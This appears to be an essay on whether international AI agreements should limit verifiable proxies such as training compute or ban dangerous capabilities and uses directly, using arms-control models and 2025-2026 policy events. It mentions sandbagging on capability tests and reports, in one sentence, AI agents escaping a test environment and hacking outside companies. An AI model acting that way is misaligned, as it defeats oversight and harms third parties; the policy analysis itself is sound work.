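# Whether verifiability should determine what AI agreements prohibit

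## What an AI agreement could limit and how compliance is checked

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states to restrict or coordinate how they build and use artificial intelligence. States might want one for the same reason they signed arms control treaties: each may prefer restraint by everyone to a race, but fear being the only one to hold back. The agreement has to name what it restricts, and rivals can check some things far more easily than others. Inspectors can count computer chips, for example, but not the ideas in a research group. Writers disagree about how much ease of checking should determine what an agreement prohibits. Some would limit only what rivals can check. Others would prohibit the dangerous capability or use by name, even where a violation might escape notice. A third group would combine both approaches in a layered agreement.

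In arms control, verification means judging whether the other parties to an agreement are complying, and monitoring means collecting the information used to make that judgement. States monitor partly with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, which need no help from the other side. Other methods need the rival's cooperation. The best known is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place where a breach could occur.

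### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting text, which the developer supplies as tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers first train a general-purpose model at length on general data, then fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour or add a skill. Inference is running a trained model, whether to answer a user or to carry out each step of a coding agent's work.

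Both activities run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a rule of thumb gives the approximate figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six arises because predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips finish the job in about 18 days. The formula covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out, for example,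 the compute that developers use when they have a model attempt problems many times and reinforce the successful attempts.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the parties limit in place of what they fear.

### What a rule could limit, from chips to uses

Chips are the most tangible thing an agreement could limit. It could cap how many a state owns, and inspectors could count them at the factory and later look for them at their declared addresses. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, identifies two gaps in such a count. A state might make chips in secret, and the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Militaries would also hesitate to tell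 a rival where to find hardware they depend on.

Data centres are easier to find than chips because large buildings with large power supplies show up in satellite images. A rival can use these images to roughly estimate the scale of a state's computing, but not to see what the machines are doing. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying or hacking could provide steady access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. A cap on the size of each data centre also wouldn't limit the size of a model, because developers can spread one training run over several sites, as Google did with its Gemini models.

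Checking a limit on training runs therefore requires the other side's help. In one method, which builds on work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, the developer keeps a transcript of the run that records the data, the settings and snapshots of the parameters along the way. The verifier repeats the computation for a sample of stretches, since repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original training. Each stretch should end at the next recorded snapshot, allowing for small differences caused by the hardware. A blunter method, which needs no transcript, restricts how states may connect chips, making very large runs slow and expensive. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that such arrangements could make a forbidden run about a hundred times as costly. Blunt rules expose few secrets, but they also hamper work that the agreement was not meant to stop.

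The share of compute that a company spends on research is harder to check, because the verifier must learn the purpose of a computation as well as its size. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a rule of this kind, under which governments would identify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Above a threshold, incentives would encourage companies to move chips and staff to inference, new applications or safety work. But an experiment and a customer's request can run on the same chips. According to Harack and colleagues, it is very difficult to classify workloads reliably even with substantial access to data on hardware use, and even when nobody is hiding anything. Automation makes research and inference harder to separate, because when AI agents do the research, much of the research compute is used for inference.

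Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. A state can give a credible account of what a known team is doing, but would find it harder to show that no other team exists. Interviews with key staff might help, and governments could arrange them sooner than new hardware. However, Harack and colleagues consider methods that rely on personnel too unreliable, and too risky for secrets, to be the only way of verifying an agreement.

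A capability limit restricts what an AI system is able to do, such as help design a biological weapon. A successful demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but a failed one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The verifier must also know that the tested model is the one in use. Banning dangerous training data would not ensure that a model lacks a prohibited ability, because it might derive dangerous methods from widely known science.

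The last category is use limits, which restrict what an AI system may be used for. A model running in a data centre leaves records that a verifier could examine with permission, but one running inside a drone or on a private computer may leave none that a rival will see. Once a developer publicly releases a model's parameters, others can modify and run it on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars, leaving outsiders very little to monitor.

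### What is verifiable now, and what could be in five years

Harack and colleagues rated six example agreements, first as if states had to implement them in 2025 and then assuming five years of serious effort.

| Example agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
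| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources in an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limitations" are that the state sending knowledge or chips must find the risk of misuse tolerable. The agreements that scored well in 2025 therefore involve sharing. Agreements that require restraint scored badly, including limits on training compute, which fall under the regulation of data centres. Compute is easier to observe than ideas or intentions because it depends on physical machines, but a treaty that capped it in 2025 would have started without a reliable way to check the cap.

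The expected change from "no" to "yes" depends on a particular design. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware in a data centre and then monitor it continuously. As the machines work, the chips or special devices in the network produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that tie the inspected state to specific data and code without revealing them. The state later submits the real data and code to a neutral data centre that the two sides built and secured together. Software there checks whether the material matches the commitments and follows the agreed rules, and only the results leave the data centre. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. The alternative, new network hardware, might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, whereas new chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share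 of machines.

If this works, states could check rules on much more than compute. The same tests could cover training data, training methods or a model's behaviour, although the weaknesses of capability testing would remain. Which rules can be checked therefore depends partly on which verification tools states choose to build.

The ratings are expert judgements, and they assume political will, which has been scarce. Their technical assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that methods improve quickly, so the "yes" for data centres is stronger than it looks. But the five years of effort may barely have begun, since in 2026 IFP was still recommending the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and research programmes to develop the tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24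 November 2026) describes how governance goals could become concrete claims that a rival can check. It cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further research and testing.

### Unseen breach and empty compliance

Two possible failures matter when choosing what an AI agreement should limit. A party could break the rule without the others finding out, or every party could follow the rule while the danger grows anyway.

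Because a state has a finite number of chips, the more of its computing a verifier can account for, the less remains for an unseen breach. If a state owns a million chips of the kind in the earlier example, and inspectors can account for what 98 per cent of them are doing, the other 20,000 could still complete the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about nine days. The percentage therefore means little by itself, and inspectors have to compare the computing they cannot account for with the size of the run they want to prevent.

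Empty compliance arises because a proxy such as compute can stop tracking what it stands for, in this case capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. If it doubled every year, a rate assumed only for illustration, then three years after signature a training run at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce the capability that had required 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signature, and inspectors would still report full compliance. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend provisions for revising size thresholds quickly, and note that some of the blunt hardware arrangements would be hard to alter when a threshold changes.

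A narrow limit on something countable makes violations easier to detect, but it is more likely to become outdated as methods improve. A ban on the dangerous capability itself avoids that problem, though a state could violate it at a site unknown to inspectors. How a government weighs the two depends on whether it worries more about a rival cheating or about new technology making the rule ineffective.

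### The July 2026 letter and the US-China dialogue

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies, as Notebookcheck reported.

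The signatories wanted the means to slow down, which they said the world "lacks" (Fortune, 2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to do so. They worried that AI companies may soon automate AI research and that no company will hold back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do worse by distrusting the other. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

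IFP examined the letter's premises and found the evidence uneven. AI is clearly taking over more research tasks, and a simple forecast by the research organisation METR puts its share at over 99 per cent by 2032. It was less clear whether this speeds up progress overall. Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend with its recent models, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The arguments that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is the right answer are more qualitative. The letter's signatories want to control the speed of automated research, which would be difficult to verify because research is among the hardest things on the list for a rival to observe.

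Governments have gone less far. China announced an AI dialogue with the United States after the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026 but did not specify its scope. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted no similar American statement at the time. The newsletter aisafetychina quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing an aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September, within the two countries' trade talks. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

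Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and would not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than arms control. A week before the two presidents met again, Bessent said the dialogue would share methods for testing models and set up direct alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

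Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would limit how AI is used, which is at the opposite end of the list from limiting chips. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

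## The case for limiting only what can be checked

Some argue that AI agreements should limit only what rivals can verify, because a promise that nobody can check restrains only the states that intended to keep it. A government that complies gives up something of military or economic value, and a rival that secretly carries on gains an advantage. A cautious government will therefore refuse to sign, or will sign and keep a secret programme as insurance, and if every party does the latter, the agreement restrains nobody.

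Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this difficulty the assurance dilemma. They quote US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable and said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. But he similarly supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, as Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

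Complying alone may also do little good. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that for some risks, a state that does so falls behind without much reducing the danger, because its rival's systems can still cause harm. They saw lawmakers in both the United States and China backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

Hawks add that some governments are less likely to cheat than others. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a limit that can't be checked constrains the United States more than it constrains a rival with fewer scruples.

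### A two-state example

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 5 | 1 |

Both governments do better if both show restraint (3 each) than if both race (1 each). But without monitoring, each does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Two sensible governments will therefore both race and get 1 each.

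Now let q be the probability that the other side detects a breach, and suppose that detection returns both states to racing. A state that cheats gets 5 if it goes undetected and 1 if it is caught, so its expected payoff is 5(1 − q) + 1q, or 5 − 4q. A state that complies gets 3, so it does at least as well as by cheating when 5 − 4q ≤ 3, or when q is at least 50 per cent.

The monitoring therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but how good it has to be depends on the stakes. If successful cheating paid 9 instead of 5, the required probability of detection would rise to 75 per cent. If it still paid 5 but sanctions cut a detected cheat's payoff from 1 to −1, the required probability would fall to a third. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, regards perfect verification as impossible. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* recommends making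 cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice.

The example assumes that monitors never accuse an innocent state. If a false alarm returns both sides to racing one time in five, the value of restraint drops to 2.6 and the required detection rate rises to 60 per cent. The example also assumes that the other side can reverse a cheat's gains. If half of all detected breaches come to light only after the cheat has secured a lasting lead, only certain detection is enough, and if every discovery comes too late, no detection rate is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises this problem for AI: a system that discovers a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. A state that expects its lead to become a permanent monopoly may also have no reason to join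 an agreement, however good the monitoring is.

The game also omits a factor that makes agreement easier. The payoff of 5 assumes that a government that cheats gains from what it builds. If both governments believed that a certain kind of system would escape its developer's control, secretly building one might be worth less than 3, and neither would need much monitoring to abstain. The assurance problem is therefore worst for AI that is dangerous to others but useful to its owner.

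### Why states do not simply open their doors

States could resolve the fear of cheating by letting inspectors in, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also show how to attack the base.

In their model, state A monitors state B, which may secretly invest in arms. In slightly simplified notation, B will comply if

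δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that B's investment succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and A can use that value to reward B. G is how much better off B would be armed than punished, k is the cost of investing, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. B loses the reward if the investment succeeds, because the new weapons then become public, or if it fails and A notices the attempt.

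Under this condition, the faster a state can develop a technology, the more closely limits on it must be monitored. If k is negligible and G is ten times S, a 2 per cent chance of success per period requires monitoring that catches about 18 per cent of attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 4 per cent and everything else stays the same, monitoring must catch about 38 per cent.

That sets a minimum for transparency. Security concerns also set a maximum, because beyond some level of transparency A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman also derive that if monitoring revealed only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be available, however tempting the prize. On this account, a verification tool that protects secrets can be more valuable than one that only detects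 more.

Two historical cases show how much governments cared about the secrets that inspections could expose. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, largely at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

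During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could observe from outside. Coe and Vaynman examine an exception, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles small and mobile enough to evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. It later proposed opening only one production facility, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

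The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are important tests of the theory, though Coe and Vaynman chose them. The theory also allows for political influences. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that leadership changes and unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

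### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and that alone is little guide to whether states can limit it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe replace the label "dual use" with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on physical appearance, how states develop and deploy the technology, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Monitors need more access when distinguishability is low, and each visit reveals more when the technology is highly integrated.

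| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | States rely on intelligence or restricted visits: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Intrusive inspection is necessary but tolerable: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes covering 24 technologies and judged that 23 of the episodes strongly support the theory. They classified the episodes themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. Only one of those five produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system and which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a large scale.

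How easily a technology can be checked can change over time. In the 1960s, US intelligence could tell Soviet military satellites from scientific ones, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed.

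A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limit them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the fact that missiles went into underground silos while space launchers stayed on open pads, so the two no longer looked alike. These explanations suggest that governments can make AI agreements easier to check by building better monitoring tools or by making the limited object easier to recognise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend early work on chips that can run models but not train them, which would do the latter.

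### What makes compute observable

Most proposals to limit only what rivals can check would limit training compute. Heim and Koessler explain why in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written when both the European Union and the United States were using compute thresholds in domestic rules. A developer can easily calculate how much compute it used, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without learning how the model works. A threshold is also hard to evade, because using less compute usually produces a less capable model.

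Compute can also be checked earlier than capabilities. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a monitor can add it up during the run. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires a model to test, and by then the state may already have what the agreement was meant to prevent. In the two-state example, limiting compute makes it more likely that a violation is detected in time to respond.

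Large amounts of compute also need large physical installations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, a site just below that size would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 18 days for one of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cheat would therefore have to build a visible site, wait, or spread the work over several sites to exceed a high threshold, but not a low one.

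Public sources still leave large gaps. Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and had no access to secret intelligence. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. They also conclude that finding hidden computing is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

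Tracking chips from the factory may be easier than hunting for secret data centres. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips. This works best for new chips, because those already sold can be counted only if their owners declare them honestly or searches find them.

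An inspector who finds AI chips can't tell what they were used to compute. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse contrast chips with uranium, whose enrichment level an inspector can measure. A computation leaves no such trace, so monitors need trustworthy records made during the run. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring with chip features, network devices and power-use sensors. They expect that a determined state could get around all three until research makes substantial progress.

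Practical trials of verification tools are small. The hardware firm Amodo, which would profit from demand for these tools, is testing one system on a single rack of chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Rivals cannot yet check even training compute well, so a government that strictly insisted on limiting only what can be checked could agree to very few limits today.

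### Where frontier compute falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems look alike from outside, and telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. States would refuse that access because the same methods support so many other products and forces. Their data do not cover limits on compute, because they excluded components such as microprocessors. They also suggest that states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities for technologies in the dead zone, which favours rules on use over compute caps.

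A compute threshold avoids part of the difficulty because it applies to every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so the monitor needs to establish only how big a run is. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option that the interwar powers did not take, which was to ban all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to decide which vehicles were military, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A threshold that covers only the largest training runs costs much less.

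Verification can still expose secrets. Daley places frontier compute "uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology, and notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and military programmes. Records that prove a run stayed below the threshold could also reveal how often a laboratory experiments or how quickly a state can mobilise its computing. A government that fears such leaks will hand over less data. Its rival will then be less certain of compliance and ask for more access, which will deepen the first government's fear. Daley proposes separating proof of compliance from everything else in the records, but it is still unproven that this can withstand a hostile state.

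On balance, very large training clusters belong in the same category as warships and aircraft, because outsiders can recognise them but inspecting them closely is risky. Smaller clusters are closer to the dead zone. As AI spreads through armies and industries, the large clusters may end up there too, as satellites did.

### A strong and a weak version

The argument so far can support two rules. The stronger rule is to prohibit only what the parties can check. The weaker rule allows other prohibitions, provided the bargain does not depend on them. A government can apply the weaker rule by assuming that its rival will break every uncheckable clause and asking whether signing is still worthwhile. If it is, those clauses can stay.

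The assurance problem justifies only the weak rule. Suppose the two states in the example can verify their main limits, and one of them also obeys an uncheckable clause that the other ignores. If obeying lowers its payoff from 3 to 2, it still does better than the 1 it would get from racing. It would do better to stay out only if the clause lowered its payoff by more than 2. NIPP's complaint about Washington's scruples is a reason to keep the burden of such clauses small and to leave out the most burdensome ones, but it doesn't show that they are all harmful.

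Most writers on AI who insist on verification need only the weak rule to support their positions. Amodei makes verification a condition for joining a freeze at all, which leaves open what else the agreement might say. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposed agreement because the parties lack trust, yet they would also restrict dangerous research, which is much harder to observe than training.

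Some advocates of compute limits do not think compute is the right thing to limit. Scher and Thiergart say that an ideal agreement might allow frontier development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They consider the science too immature to specify such a rule, so they use a threshold on training compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability tests track the danger better, but risk and capability are much harder to measure than compute. They would use compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and generally not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs.

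Even these advocates expect the proxy to weaken as training methods improve, and Daley defends it only for the near term. Baker and colleagues add that verifying a limit perfectly would not show whether it makes anyone safer, which requires a separate analysis.

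## The case for prohibiting dangerous capabilities and uses directly

Even advocates of compute limits concede that compute is only a proxy for danger. Others conclude that governments should directly prohibit the AI systems they fear, such as those that can design a pathogen or escape their developers' control, and then work out how to detect them. A compute cap would stop a huge model that only translates books and permit a small one that designs pathogens. A direct prohibition would also stay relevant longer, since states will presumably still want to prevent engineered pandemics in twenty years.

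Prohibiting a dangerous capability directly also lets more people recognize a breach and object to it. An engineer may not know how many FLOP a training run used, but can tell that colleagues are building something the government has promised never to build. Under a compute cap, that engineer has nothing to report as long as the run stays below the limit. A foreign minister would also find it easier to rouse the public against a machine for designing plagues than against a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a 10²⁵ limit. This advantage depends on whether condemnation restrains states that expect to escape detection.

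### How a rule comes apart from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, states the objection to proxies in general terms. Lawmakers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they regulate something easier to define. The rule is misspecified when enforcing its text fails to achieve its purpose. A ban on vehicles in a park, an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, is overinclusive if its purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. The same ban is underinclusive if it is meant to stop loud music, because people can carry speakers in on foot.

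The parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a system that sent a missile onto an orbital path but brought it down on its target before it completed a circuit. This did not violate the treaty, because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round at least once, but the system could still strike the United States from space and evade its early-warning system. The United States eventually extended its warning system to track these missiles, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that covered them.

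Numerical limits can also become outdated quickly. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. It raised the limit repeatedly as foreign computers caught up, and by the end of 2000 the limit was 85 billion, more than 400 times the original. By then buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit did little to restrict access to computing power. The government still used the same measure until 2006. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that compute thresholds will become outdated in a similar way, because cheaper computing will push more harmless models over the threshold and better algorithms will let more dangerous ones stay under it.

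Despite these cases, proxies can still be useful to lawmakers. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though it prohibits some safe driving and allows some unsafe driving. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that the US government almost certainly needed a compute threshold for the reporting rules it adopted in 2023. It recommends avoiding proxies where possible, stating a rule's purpose in its text, and reviewing and updating the rule often. If the 1967 treaty had said that the parties meant to prevent nuclear attack from space, the United States might have had firmer grounds to object.

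Rules that describe a capability can go wrong in the same way. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the US, defined an autonomous vehicle by its ability to drive itself without active human intervention. Many new cars already had automatic collision avoidance, which briefly takes control from the driver, so the law technically covered them too. The legislature had to repeal it and write a more detailed definition.

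### Superintelligence, red lines and harmful uses

Supporters of direct prohibitions disagree about what to prohibit. The broadest proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released it in October 2025 and soon reported almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

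Others would prohibit a step toward superintelligence, usually recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, urged governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that US Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

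Red lines are limits that no AI system or user should cross, whatever the benefit. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement on them. According to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, the statement favours enforcing the lines through both domestic regulation and international collaboration. In September 2025 three non-profits organised a broader appeal, the *Global call for AI red lines*, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent organisation to carry it out.

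Use prohibitions restrict what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. Military uses have received the most diplomatic attention. One example is the principle on human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. At a September 2026 forum in New York co-sponsored by Brakel's institute, ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that November.

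Other critics object to compute thresholds because they ignore the harm that small systems do. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch tax agency, which looked for benefits fraud with a simple algorithm that needed very little compute. The algorithm took account of dual nationality and income, and wrongly flagged many people from minorities and poor families. The consequences included unjust debts, separated families and suicides. Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, would judge systems by who uses them, for what purpose and with what effect, with compute as one input among several.

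Van der Geest's argument is a good one for domestic regulation, but it is weaker for agreements between rival states. The Dutch algorithm harmed people in the Netherlands, so other governments had little reason to bargain over it. States negotiate mainly about what others might do to them or to everyone. The argument applies to treaties only where a small system could cause harm across borders, for example by helping someone make a pathogen.

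### What would show a breach

A prohibition can serve as a standard for condemnation only if people can recognise a violation. The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute published, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". A note on context describes the goal of many AI companies as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Because the ban covers development, evidence that a finished system fits this description would come too late. But work towards superintelligence looks much like ordinary work on a better model. The clearest early evidence would be a company's statement that it is trying to build superintelligence, but the company could stop saying so and continue the work.

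It would also be hard to tell when to lift the ban. Under the statement, it would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement is a one-sentence appeal and doesn't specify who decides whether these conditions are met, but a treaty would have to.

The *Global call for AI red lines* asks for lines that are "clear and verifiable" but leaves the choice of specific lines open. Until governments choose them, nobody can say what evidence would show a breach.

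A limit on recursive self-improvement is more specific but would be hard to apply, as a recent attempt to measure such improvement shows. Anthropic commissioned METR to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, supposedly because it could help other companies develop similar techniques. A rival government would probably see less than an evaluator the company had invited, and a company might resist showing it the records that would settle the matter.

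Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Suppose engineers direct a model to write code for its successor. The original model has not changed, and people still decide what the successor should be, but AI has helped build better AI. A treaty would have to specify whether this counts as self-improvement, and how much human direction would make it permissible.

Some use bans are easier to verify because violations can leave visible evidence, such as the victims of a cyberattack or the wreckage of an autonomous weapon. Even so, investigators may struggle to show how the AI system was involved. A drone that selected its own target can cause the same damage as one guided by a soldier, and the military that launched the attack holds the records that distinguish them.

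### The US bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either would be illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, so its wording could influence a treaty.

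The first definition sets a much lower bar than the 2025 statement, since a system would only have to match humans on a broad range of tasks rather than far outperform them on nearly all tasks. The summary also leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. The second definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody could safely test for it because a complete demonstration would cause the catastrophe.

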